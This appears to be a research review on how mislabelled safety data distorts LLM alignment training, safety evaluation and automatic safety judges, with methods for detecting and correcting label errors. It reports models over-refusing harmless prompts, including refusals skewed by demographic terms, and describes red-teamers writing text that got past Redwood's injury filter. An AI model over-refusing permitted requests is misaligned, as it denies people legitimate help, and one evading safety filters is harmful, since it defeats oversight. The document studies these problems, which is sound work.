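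The "certifiable" part is a fixed penalty that applies whenever the average cost exceeds the limit. Pandit and colleagues prove that if the penalty weight is at least the maximum reward divided by ε, the best policy under this penalty exceeds the limit by at most ε. With a maximum reward of 10 and an ε of 0.01, the weight would have to be at least 1,000. In practice they use a moderate weight. They acknowledge that the limit still applies on average, and the cost is still learned. But their scores lie between 0 and 1, so safe replies can't offset harmful ones with negative costs.

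On 120 prompts designed to get around safeguards, the new method gave 106 safe replies and Safe RLHF gave 22. But the new cost model classified the replies, so any harmful reply it misclassified counted as safe. In a separate comparison, human judges rated the new method's reply less harmful 677 times and more harmful 455 times, which is a smaller but more trustworthy advantage.

### A constraint for every example

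A limit on the average can also hide serious violations on particular prompts. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) therefore turns each training example into a separate constraint. The probability of a refusal must be above a minimum for an unsafe prompt and below a maximum for a safe one. Each constraint has its own multiplier, as in the state-by-state bans for robots.

Individual labels have much more influence under pointwise constraints than under a limit on the average. With an average limit over 12,000 prompts, one wrong label changes the average refusal probability by at most one part in 12,000. If somebody labels a question about killing weeds as unsafe under pointwise constraints, the multiplier for that question keeps rising until the model refuses to answer it. Correctly labelled questions about gardening push the model towards answering, and a large network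 may fit all the labels by memorising the wrong one as an exception.

Hounie and colleagues allow for outliers by letting examples fall short of the constraint by some slack, which they penalize. If the penalty for a slack of u is ku², the best slack for an example is its multiplier divided by 2k. With k at 10, an example whose multiplier reaches 4 may fall short by 0.2. Examples that conflict most with the rest of the data get the most slack, which helps if their labels are wrong. But a correctly labelled prompt that is hard for the model also gets slack, and the method cannot distinguish it from a mislabelled one.

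In the safety experiment, pointwise constraints reduced the average violation among the worst 5% of cases to 0.09, compared with 0.31 under an average limit. The model trained with pointwise constraints refused every unsafe test prompt and lost 5% on a measure of helpfulness, while the alternatives lost 9% at the same refusal rate. Slack made the model less safe on another test set, where the share of harmless replies fell from 96% without slack to 77% with k at 20 and 60% with k at 10.

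They didn't measure how many labels were wrong. The unsafe prompts came from a filtered part of BeaverTails, where about one label in ten is wrong. BeaverTails also labels each question and answer together, so a harmless question with a harmful answer could become a prompt the model must refuse, unless the filter removed it. If the test set contains such prompts, refusing them counts as a success.

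### When one label decides which reply wins

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of replies, making the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. It uses neither a reward model nor a cost model. SafeDPO adds safety labels and reverses the preference if the preferred reply is labelled unsafe and the other safe (*BSO*, 2026).

Suppose raters find instructions for a bomb more helpful than a refusal. With correct labels, SafeDPO swaps the pair and the model learns to refuse. If one reply is mislabeled, both have the same label, so SafeDPO doesn't swap them and the model learns to give the instructions. If the question is harmless but the helpful answer is wrongly labeled unsafe, SafeDPO swaps the pair and the model learns to refuse harmless questions. In these cases, a wrong label reverses which reply the model learns to prefer, while in Safe RLHF it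 shifts a score that other evidence can correct.

Ordinary DPO has a related problem when the preferred reply is only the better of two bad ones. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used the language model GPT-4o-mini to check 43,452 pairs of replies from PKU-SafeRLHF, the Safe RLHF project's public dataset. The model labelled the preferred reply unsafe in 82.2% of them. Across these pairs and others from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, only 10,931 of 92,840 had a safe preferred reply and an unsafe rejected one.

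### The Helpful and Harmless audit

Chehbouni and colleagues audited the Helpful and Harmless data by hand. The crowdworkers who built the harmless part had tried to provoke a chatbot, with no definition of harm to guide them. Some asked about violent crimes, while one asked what the chatbot would write with alphabet soup.

The auditors read about 4,200 conversations, a random tenth of those that the crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful:

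- 11.8% were acceptable, because the chatbot refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request.
- 44.5% were harmless only because the chatbot had failed, for instance by repeating the question or writing nonsense.
- 43.7% were harmful, and the crowdworkers had chosen them because the alternative was worse.

Each conversation had only one auditor, so the exact shares are uncertain. The harmful conversations aren't necessarily the crowdworkers' mistakes, because "less harmful" need not mean "safe", as with the split pairs.

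Chehbouni and colleagues then used DPO to train three older language models, chosen because they had had little safety training. Each learned from the helpful data alone, from the full dataset, and from a version without any prompts that mentioned one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". The test was XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that resemble them. The table shows how often the models refused, in per cent:

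| Model | Safe prompts: helpful only / full / filtered | Unsafe prompts: helpful only / full / filtered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 / 33.7 / 23.2 | 0.1 / 61.2 / 49.2 |
| Pythia | 0.1 / 16.0 / 17.2 | 1.4 / 44.2 / 39.3 |
| OPT | 0.1 / 26.0 / 21.4 | 1.0 / 62.5 / 59.3 |

Models trained on the full dataset refused many unsafe prompts, but also up to a third of the safe ones. Some of these replies probably expressed confusion instead, because the researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also catches "I'm so sorry I don't understand". GPT-2 said "sorry" in 20% of its replies after training on the full data, and in 0.1% after training on only the helpful part. This difference is consistent with the many failed replies among the preferred replies in the data.

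Refusal rates also varied with the demographic group named in the prompt. The researchers took 50 safe and unsafe prompts about discrimination and inserted each of the 50 identity terms in turn. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of the safe prompts about African Americans and 88% of those about Hispanic people, but 30% of those containing "young" and 20% of those containing "older". "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part of the dataset, among attempts to provoke the chatbot, while "young" and "old" appear more often in the helpful part. Filtering out the identity terms reduced refusals for almost all groups.

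This supports the auditors' explanation that the models learned to associate some groups with harm. It doesn't show that wrong labels were the cause, because the filter removed whole prompts and corrected no labels. The filter also reduced the share of unsafe prompts that the models refused, by 12 percentage points for GPT-2.

Over-refusal can arise even when every label is right. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trace it to harmless wording in harmful training prompts. If a model learns to refuse many harmful prompts that begin with "Write a tutorial on", it may start to refuse harmless requests for tutorials too.

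### Experiments that flip labels

Researchers could isolate the effect of wrong labels by flipping a known share of the safe and unsafe labels, retraining a language model, and counting both its harmful answers and its refusals of harmless requests. Such experiments seem to be rare, and the closest studies, from 2025 and 2026, each leave out part of this procedure.

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, flipped 10%, 20% and 40% of the preferences in a version of PKU-SafeRLHF and tested the resulting models on clean data. Replies from models trained with DPO won markedly fewer safety comparisons as the noise increased. Methods designed for noisy preferences deteriorated less, but their results still worsened at 40%.

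The method that held up best, one of Yang and colleagues' own, also used a cost model from the Safe RLHF project. That cost model was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF before anyone flipped the preferences, so the method had information the other methods lacked.

Even when no noise was added to the preferences, an automatic judge found that one of the larger models gave harmful replies to 26.57% of test prompts after ordinary DPO, but only 6.64% and 4.39% after two methods designed for noisy data. This could mean the original preferences contain many errors, but a third such method did worse than DPO, at 37.94%. Yang and colleagues also report no measure of over-refusal, and a model that refused every prompt would look perfectly safe on these tests.

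Other experiments measured only the effect on reward models. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that reward models' safety scores stayed fairly stable until 30% to 40% of the preference labels were flipped. *SAFER* (2025) flipped only 0.5% to 5%, but on the pairs that mattered most for safety. The reward models became substantially worse at judging safety while remaining about as good at judging ordinary conversation. A small share of wrong labels can therefore do more damage than a large one if they are on such pairs.

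Real label errors probably lie somewhere between these extremes. Most of the disputed labels that Suleymanov and colleagues examined in PKU-SafeRLHF involved borderline replies, such as neutral facts that could still help someone do harm. The researchers conclude that the disputes reflect systematic differences between two safety policies, not random noise. Experiments with random flips may therefore overstate how robust training is.

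Correcting suspected errors gives indirect evidence of what wrong labels do. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 25% of Helpful and Harmless preferences that a model disputed. A language model trained on the result with DPO beat its starting version in 55.7% of comparisons, compared with 51.0% for training on the original preferences. These comparisons measure general quality rather than safety, and the reversed preferences may suit the judge's taste without being more correct. *CleanRM* (2026) reports safer language models after correcting for noise in the reward model's training data.

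Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, measured both kinds of failure, but without a known error rate. In their method, a language model answers fixed questions about each prompt and reply, such as whether the prompt asks for a specific method, and written rules turn the answers into a preference. One misreading can reverse that preference, so if the model mistakes a harmless cooking question for a request for chemical instructions, the rules rank a refusal above a useful answer.

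The model that produced the original labels read the prompt separately with each reply, so it could interpret the same prompt in two ways. For the new labels, it read the prompt once and used that interpretation for both replies. Lyu and Rahmani trained a language model on the same 465 pairs under each labelling, five times each. With the new labels, the language model refused 40.82% of harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones, about three percentage points fewer than with the original labels. It refused 84.98% of toxic prompts with the new labels, and Lyu and Rahmani detected no difference from the original labels.

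The new labels are more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. In a separate check on 200 prompts, the labelling model produced no usable output for eight, all of them harmful prompts about self-harm.

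## Can a very low failure rate be shown with imperfect labels?

After training, developers test a system on new cases and count its failures. Confirming that failures are very rare takes many tests, and somebody has to label each result correctly.

### No failures in n tests

If a system fails in a fraction p of cases, the chance that n independent tests show no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. By this calculation, which statisticians call the rule of three, developers who see no failures in n tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

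*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to public collections of harmful prompts. A model that gives no harmful reply to 520 prompts could have a failure rate as high as 0.57%. With 2,100 prompts, the bound is 0.14%. If the true rate is 0.1%, a test with 313 prompts has a 73% chance of showing no failures. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts.

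The tests also have to cover different cases, because 3,000 tries of one prompt are weak evidence about other prompts. Repeating each prompt is also useful. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that models sometimes failed when researchers repeated a prompt unchanged. If a prompt produces a harmful reply 1% of the time, a single try will probably miss it, but 1,000 users who send it will get about ten harmful replies.

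Readers can apply the rule only if they know what the developer counted. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results from several AI companies. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks that were each attempted 30 times, so readers can't use either number directly as n. If a developer reports 0% without giving the number of tests, there may still have been failures, because the figure could be rounded.

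### What more tests can't fix

The rule of three applies to labelled failures, which may not be all the failures. Suppose labellers miss a share β of failures at random and raise no false alarms. The bound on the true rate then rises to

3 / ((1 − β)n)

After 3,000 tests with no labelled failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1% if the labels miss no failures, 0.125% if they miss 20% and 0.2% if they miss 50%. Developers can make up for random misses like these by running more tests.

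More tests don't help if the labellers always miss the same kind of failure. Suppose one in 1,000 of a chatbot's replies recommends two drugs that are dangerous together, and none of the labellers knows about the interaction. The test will show no failures, even after three million replies. The rule of three would then put the failure rate below one in a million, when it is really one in 1,000.

False alarms are easier to deal with than missed failures. If labellers wrongly flag 15 of 3,000 replies (0.5%), someone can recheck those 15 in an afternoon, but a missed failure could be any of the other 2,985.

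### An injury filter for stories

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to build a filter that would almost never fail. One language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A second model, the filter, estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury. The researchers treated any injury that got past the filter as a catastrophe. They picked injuries partly because people without special training can recognise them.

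Even this simple idea needed a careful definition. A sentence counted as injurious if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than it seemed. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death also counted, and a separate document covered edge cases.

Each snippet consisted of the three sentences and the continuation. More than 100 people labelled them, but 25 people supplied over 95% of the labels. The training set had 166,210 snippets, and 89% of them got only one label. Labellers could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and the researchers counted "unsure" as an injury to make the filter more cautious.

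The final filter also used a very low threshold, rejecting any sentence with an estimated injury probability above 0.18%. A threshold this low can block everything if labellers raise too many false alarms, but this one blocked only 24.5% of harmless test snippets.

The rejections barely reduced the quality of the text because the first model could write another sentence. When people compared filtered and unfiltered text, they preferred the filtered version 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. A robot in a narrow corridor may have fewer alternatives when an action is rejected.

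### Two missed injuries, or none, or seven

For the main test, Ziegler and colleagues collected 100,033 new snippets and had two people label each one. A more trusted auditor settled disagreements. The filter missed two of the 2,447 snippets that the final labels marked as injurious, or 0.08%. They estimate that about one in 45,000 sentences that the filter accepts would contain an injury.

With only two misses, chance alone makes the miss rate uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.01% to 0.3%. The researchers had trained four versions of the filter, which missed two, three, two and two injuries, so the test couldn't show which was best.

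The result is also sensitive to a handful of labels:

| Labels | Injuries missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 2 of 2,447 | 0.08% |
| Five more missed injuries among the "safe" labels | 7 of 2,452 | 0.29% |
| Both published misses relabelled "safe" | 0 of 2,445 | 0% |

Five hidden injuries would be hard to find among the roughly 73,700 snippets that the filter accepted with a "safe" label. Someone would have to reread about 33,000 of those snippets to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the injuries.

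The case in the last row is also a real possibility. In one of the two misses, a character tells Logan that he didn't look so good the last time they met. The researchers thought Logan had probably been hurt or ill, but said he might have been drunk. In the other, the text hints that somebody died in the past, which the researchers called technically an injury. If both labels were changed to "safe", the filter would have no recorded misses, but by the rule of three its miss rate could still be as high as 0.12%.

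### What the auditor could settle

The two labellers disagreed on 391 snippets, which is only 0.39% of the test set but equals 16% of the number of injuries. An auditor can correct a mistake made by one labeller, but never sees the snippets that both labellers called safe.

The disagreements give a rough idea of how many injuries both labellers missed. Suppose each labeller independently misses a share m of injuries. They then disagree on a share 2m(1 − m) of the injuries and both miss a share m². If half of the 391 disagreements were about real injuries, m is about 4%, and both labellers would have missed about four injuries. If all 391 were about real injuries, m is about 9%, and both would have missed about 19.

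The labellers could therefore plausibly have missed five injuries, but these affect the result only if the filter missed them too. A filter whose errors were independent of the labellers' errors would catch nearly all of them. But this filter was trained on labels from similar people, so it may miss the same indirect hints.

An auditor is also less useful when labellers disagree because the definition is unclear or their judgements differ. Ziegler and colleagues ran a second test in which contractors tried to write injuries that the filter would miss. Labellers disagreed on 10.2% of these adversarial examples. The auditor gives each one a final label, but a different auditor might have labelled some of them differently.

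A misunderstanding with the labelling company made this worse by leaving labellers without an "unsure" option for the test snippets. The researchers say that, as a result, labellers marked many borderline adversarial examples as injuries.

### The researchers' second thoughts

Adding earlier adversarial examples to the filter's training data doubled the average time contractors needed to find a new one, from 13 minutes to 26. On ordinary text, the filter missed two injuries both before and after this training.

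Redwood's researchers later wrote that they had fallen well short of their goal and that their first announcement had been too positive. The extra training hadn't reduced failures on ordinary text or eliminated blatant failures. After publication, one of the researchers took about 40 minutes to produce a passage in which a character unmistakably dies on the spot. The filter gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, which was low enough for it to pass.

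They also concluded that most of the contractors' examples were borderline. The instructions had rewarded contractors for getting any injury past the filter, however slight or indirect. A typical example only implied that somebody had been hurt the day before. The filter was therefore trained on few blatant injuries in unusual wording, and the researchers suspected that it had partly learned to recognise the contractors' style.

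The doubled search time is hard to interpret for the same reason. It mostly measures how long people took to find text that barely counted as a failure, by a threshold the labellers didn't always agree on, and it tells us much less about serious failures.

### Errors in older test sets

Most test sets get less checking than Redwood's. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) looked for wrong labels in ten popular test sets of images, text and sound. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five crowdworkers judged each flagged item chosen for checking. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of these flags.

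The researchers estimate that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. The figure was about 6% for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and 0.15% for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. These are minimum figures because nobody checked the unflagged labels. Even on MNIST, a classifier that was always right would appear to fail at least 0.15% of the time, and it could get a perfect score only by reproducing the wrong labels.

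Correcting the labels didn't change how models ranked on ImageNet. But on the mislabelled images, larger models matched the original wrong labels more often, and the correct labels less often, than smaller models did. Northcutt and colleagues calculate that one smaller model would overtake a larger one if the share of mislabelled images rose by 6%.

Wrong labels can raise a safety filter's score in the same way. If labellers overlook a hazard in both the training and test data, a filter that learns to ignore the hazard will score better than one that catches it.

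### How reliable are automatic judges?

Since people can't read hundreds of thousands of replies, developers now often use language models to judge them. In some comparisons, the models' labels agreed well with human labels. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), the majority vote of five models matched the majority vote of three people on 92.2% of 500 replies. *Chain of Risk* (2026) found that models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.71 to 0.74, but it checked only 80 examples.

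Agreement of 92% may be enough to compare a model that fails 40% of the time with one that fails 10% of the time, but developers need much higher agreement to confirm a failure rate of 0.1%.

It also matters whether a judge misses unsafe replies or flags safe ones. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process speech, an automatic judge missed 3 of 186 unsafe replies and flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. *SARSteer* divides the three misses by all 500 replies and gets 0.6%, but the share of unsafe replies missed (β) is 1.6%. *SARSteer* argues that its failure rates are upper bounds because the judge mostly errs by flagging safe replies. That is reasonable if the judge's error rates hold for all the replies. But the judge flagged 13.7% of safe replies (α), so even a model that never failed would appear to fail on about one reply in seven.

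Judges also vary a lot. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four specialised safety judges on 50 unsafe and 50 safe replies. They then had a language model retell the replies as stories. A person who labelled the retold versions gave all of them the same labels as before, but some of the judges did much worse:

| Judge | Unsafe replies missed | Missed after retelling | Safe replies flagged |
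|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% | 2% | 12% |
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% |

The best figure, 2%, is one miss in 50. A 95% interval around it runs from almost zero to about 11%.

The least favourable results come from replies to adversarial prompts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges' labels with 6,642 human labels. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. For several kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong.

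The way the researchers chose the replies probably explains part of this. To save money, they had people label only replies that a fifth automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. That judge was therefore wrong about every harmless reply in the sample, so other judges were more likely to be wrong about those replies too. The study also can't show how many harmful replies the judges would miss in ordinary use, because nobody read the replies that the fifth judge had passed.

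Other cases have no clear answer for a judge to match. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two researchers labelled 240 replies, a sample that deliberately included many on which automatic judges disagreed. After discussing their differences, the researchers could call only 132 replies clearly safe or clearly harmful. GPT-4o matched them on 103 of those, or 78%. Even with the detailed form that Bentley and colleagues used for conversations about suicide, disagreement was 34% on one item, about guiding users to human care.

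*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models judging safety gave the same verdict when a reply was translated into other languages. Most were fairly consistent about violence and similar harms, but less so about areas such as financial advice. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated most replies in these less consistent areas unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. The other judges mostly rated them safe. The study had no human labels, so it measured consistency rather than accuracy, and the disagreement between Haiku and the other judges looks more like a difference in policy than a mistake.

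Small models can disagree even more. The three judges in *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) were unanimous on only about 22% of roughly 280,000 responses. Three judges choosing between two labels by coin toss would be unanimous 25% of the time, though some of the 15 benchmarks may have allowed more than two answers. The paper uses the majority vote for its main results.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

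Developers can correct a measured failure rate if they know how often the judge errs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends subtracting α from the measured rate and dividing the result by 1 − α − β, the same calculation that gave the number of hazards in the million-state example.

People estimate α and β by labelling a sample of the replies the judge has labelled, but these error rates may not hold for another model's replies. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), the same judge marked two models' answers to biology exam questions, and 1 − α − β was 0.38 for one model and only 0.09 for the other. Using one model's error rates to correct both scores can make the worse model look better, with a confidence interval that excludes the true value.

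Human judgements can also depend on the model being judged. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues disagreed more about how GPT-5 acknowledged its limits than about how any of the other three models did. Developers should therefore measure labelling errors again for each new model.

In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) include the uncertainty about α and β in the test. They adjust the highest acceptable failure rate, L, for label errors in the same way as a cautious filter's threshold, to α + (1 − α − β)L. The model passes only if its measured failure rate is clearly below this adjusted limit.

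The margin depends on the number of human labels. Suppose L is 0.1%, α is 1% and β is 10%. The formula gives 1.089%, while a model that never fails has a measured rate of 1%, so the test has to detect a difference of 0.089 percentage points. With 1,000 human-labelled safe replies, the standard error of the estimate for α is 0.31 points, more than three times that difference.

People would have to label about 34,000 safe replies for a perfect model to have even a 50% chance of passing, no matter how many the judge labelled. Without the judge, they could show the same thing by reading 3,000 replies and finding no failures. An automatic judge saves work when the limit is less strict, such as the 25% limit in Feng and colleagues' simulations. The researchers also warn that their guarantee is relative to the human labels, so it carries over any bias in them.

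## Which repairs reduce the damage from wrong labels?

Developers who distrust their labels can collect more of them, look for incorrect ones, or change the training so that errors do less harm. Every repair depends on an assumption about how the errors arise. If that assumption is false, the repair may not help, or may even add new errors.

### Three labels instead of one

The simplest repair is to ask three people about each case and take the majority answer. If each person errs independently 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them err:

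3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

With five people, the figure falls to 0.9%.

The benefit can be greater still when hazards are rare, because random false alarms seldom coincide. Take the million states again, with 1,000 hazards, an α of 1% and a β of 10%:

| Rule | Hazards missed | False alarms | "Unsafe" labels that are right | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 100 | 9,990 | 8% | 0 |
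| Majority of three | 28 | 298 | 77% | 2,000,000 |
| "Unsafe" if any of three people says so | 1 | 29,671 | 3% | 2,000,000 |
| Majority of three, but only for states first labelled "unsafe" | 109 | 199 | 82% | 21,780 |

The rule in the last row needs about 1% of the extra labels and removes 98% of the false alarms. But it leaves slightly more missed hazards than a single label does, because nobody rechecks the states that the first person called safe. Repairing false-safe labels takes many more extra labels than repairing false-unsafe ones, because the 100 missed hazards are scattered among 989,110 "safe" labels.

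These figures hold only if people make errors independently. Suppose each person errs 10% of the time, but half of those errors come from the 5% of cases that mislead everybody. A majority of three is then wrong 5.8% of the time instead of 2.8%, and adding more people cannot bring the error rate below 5%.

Majority voting makes wrong labels more likely for hazards that most people miss. In the earlier example of dim stairs, each labeller wrongly called the stairs safe 60% of the time. A majority of three would call them safe 65% of the time, and a majority of five 68%. For a hazard like this, having one person inspect the stairs with a torch would help more than having any number of people label the same dark photograph.

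### Weighting raters by their error rates

A majority vote gives a careless rater as much influence as a careful one. The 1979 Dawid–Skene method estimates how often each rater mistakes safe states for unsafe ones and the reverse, then weights their answers accordingly. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the method assumes each rater behaves consistently and that, for a given true label, raters err independently.

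Suppose 10% of the cells in a hospital wing are unsafe, and three technicians label one of them:

| Technician | α | β | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% | Unsafe |
| B | 20% | 40% | Safe |
| C | 20% | 40% | Safe |

The majority says "safe". To weigh the answers, the method multiplies the base rate by the chance of each technician's answer, once for each possible truth:

if unsafe: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0144

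if safe: 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.00576

The probability that the cell is unsafe is 0.0144 / (0.0144 + 0.00576), or 71%. Technician A's label outweighs the other two because A so rarely raises a false alarm.

Nobody knows the flip rates in advance, so the method estimates them by alternating between two steps, which *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) sets out. It can start by provisionally treating the majority votes as correct and counting how often each technician disagrees with them. The first step uses these flip rates to calculate the probability that each cell is unsafe, as above. The second step uses those probabilities to re-estimate the flip rates and the base rate. For example, if the probabilities for all the cells add up to 20, and the cells that A called safe contribute 2 of that 20, then A's β is 10%. The program repeats both steps until the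 estimates barely change.

Shared mistakes can ruin the result. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls independence the model's key assumption. Suppose B and C secretly copy each other and always give the same label. If their errors were independent, they could agree every time only if neither ever erred (or both always did). The model will therefore normally treat B and C as infallible and give A's warnings no weight.

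Language models that learned from similar text are a milder case of the same problem. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method to merge two language models' labels for code comments, again assuming that the models err independently. Flip rates cannot be estimated from two raters alone, so the study started the calculation from 400 human labels. Its results depend heavily on those labels and on its initial assumption that the models are mostly right.

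The basic method also ignores how hard each case is, so it gives a technician the same β for a bright staircase and a dark one.

More fundamentally, the model gives every case exactly one true label and treats any other answer as an error. If most nurses on the ward accept the risk in the corridor where patients practise walking, the method will give a cautious nurse a high α and discount all her warnings, including one about a wet floor that her colleagues overlooked. The method cannot record that she sees hazards accurately but applies a stricter standard.

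### Confident learning

Because it is expensive to collect several labels for everything, developers often let software choose which labels to check. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) set out one of the best-known methods in *Confident Learning*. It needs only one label per item and works in four steps:

1. Split the data into parts and train a classifier for each part on all the others, so that no label influences its own check.
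2. For each class, average the classifier's probability for that class over the items that carry its label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Count an item as a probable error if its probability for the other class reaches that class's threshold. If it reaches both thresholds, the higher probability decides.
4. Use these counts to estimate how many labels of each kind are wrong, then remove or recheck the most suspicious ones.

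The separate thresholds allow for a classifier that is more confident about one class than another. In the million-state example, suppose the classifier can tell hazards from safe states by their appearance. It learns that people label 90% of hazards and 1% of safe states as unsafe, and it uses these rates as its "unsafe" scores. Most "unsafe" labels are false alarms on states that score 1%, so the threshold for "unsafe" is only about 8%. The 100 missed hazards all score 90%, well above that threshold. The false alarms have a "safe" score of 99%, which just reaches the threshold for "safe", so the method finds all 10,090 errors.

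Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method can find every label error even when the classifier is somewhat inaccurate. The proof assumes that each item has one true label, that the chance of each wrong label depends only on the item's true class, and that the classifier's inaccuracy stays within a limit.

### Comparisons of error detectors

Goswami, Sanil and colleagues compared confident learning with three other methods for detecting wrong labels in *AQuA*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. They flipped up to 40% of the labels in 16 datasets of images, text, tables and time series. The best detector was SimiFeat, and confident learning came last overall. SimiFeat compares each label with the labels of similar items, as does the algorithm in the audit of eleven safety datasets.

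All the detectors performed worse on instance-dependent errors than on uniformly random ones, and cleaning made little difference to the classifiers trained afterwards. On a hate speech dataset with instance-dependent errors, removing the items flagged by SimiFeat, the best detector, lowered the classifier's F1 from 68.5 to 63.1, while cleaning with confident learning, the worst detector, raised it to 71.5. The scores weight each class by its size, so errors on rare hazards barely affect them. On a credit card dataset in which fraud is very rare, the classifier scored about 100 without any cleaning.

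Later work used errors that occurred naturally. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, let each detector flag as many labels as were actually wrong, and measured the share of errors it missed:

| Image dataset | Wrong labels | Missed by the best detector | Missed by the best version of confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, combined labels | 9% | 23% | 30% |
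| CIFAR-10N, worst labels | 40% | 13% | 16% |
| Clothing1M | 38% | 28% | 33% |
| Food-101N | 19% | 33% | 44% |

The most reliable detector of wrong labels averaged a classifier's predictions over the whole of training, then compared the average score for the given label with that of the highest-scoring other label. Averaging helps because a network tends to learn the general pattern first and memorise wrong labels later.

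In the first row, having people recheck 9% of the data would cut the error rate from 9% to about 2%. Rechecking a random 9% would cut it only to about 8%. Both figures optimistically assume that the checkers never err. In *DONKII* (Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues, 2023), even expert annotators checking data for training language models sometimes missed crucial details and changed their answers after discussion.

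### Rare hazards that resemble safe cases

Detectors flag labels that don't fit the pattern, which can include correct labels on unusual hazards. Suppose 10,000 hospital doorways look identical to a classifier, but 100 of them contain a glass door. At the usual flip rates, people correctly label 90 of the glass doors unsafe, miss the other 10, and wrongly label 99 open doorways unsafe. The classifier gives every doorway the same 1.9% chance of an "unsafe" label, so a detector that relies on it can't separate the 90 correct "unsafe" labels from the 99 false ones.

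If software switches all 189 doorways from "unsafe" to "safe", the number of missed glass doors rises from 10 to 100. If a person inspects the 189 doorways instead, they correct the false alarms and keep the 90 correct labels. Both repairs miss the original 10 glass doors, because a "safe" label on a doorway looks normal.

*Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024), a survey with its own benchmark, found that detectors usually discard a larger share of the rarer class in real data. Filtering also needed a correctly labelled validation set. When the researchers used noisy validation data to choose the settings, filtering gave no improvement, and removing nothing often seemed to be the best setting. Detectors that did well on uniformly random errors didn't reliably do well on realistic ones.

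In the survey, having people relabel the most suspicious 10% of items worked better than discarding them. On most datasets, it also improved the final classifier more than relabelling a random 10%.

Detectors of wrong labels can also fail when most of a class's labels are wrong. Pickler and colleagues found that most detectors did no better than random guessing on one Clothing1M category, which had 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones. "Unsafe" labels could easily be mostly wrong too, since only 8% of them were right in the million-state example.

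Detectors also perform poorly when errors are scarce. For *LEMoN* (2024), researchers inspected the 200 images that their detector ranked as most suspicious in each of two standard collections. Only 10% of these images were mislabeled in one collection and 20.5% in the other. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) reports that confident learning found only about 42% of the wrong labels in medical images of pneumonia.

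### CleanRM: many noisy labels and a few clean ones

Developers can also leave the wrong labels in place and correct for them during training. The corrected loss from the theory of noisy labels uses one pair of flip rates, α and β, for the whole dataset. *CleanRM* uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate separate flip rates for each reply.

A neural network first guesses the two flip rates for each reply. The program uses them to turn the recorded label into an estimate of the true one. With "safe" as 1 and "unsafe" as 0, the estimate is

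(label − β) / (1 − α − β)

If both rates are 10%, a "safe" label becomes 1.125 and an "unsafe" label becomes −0.125. Over many labels, these values average to the right answer.

Next, the program compares these estimates with the trusted labels. It uses a technique called optimal transport to match noisy examples with trusted ones so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The mismatch is smaller when the texts are similar and the labels agree. The network adjusts its flip rates to reduce this total, and a reward model then trains on a loss corrected with those rates.

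The researchers tested the method on three datasets, including PKU-SafeRLHF, where they grouped ratings of harm severity into two classes. They kept 5% of the training labels as the trusted set and added artificial errors to the rest. They used a separate model, trained on the original labels, to set which replies were likelier to get a wrong label. In an additional sensitivity test, they used average flip rates from 5% to 20%.

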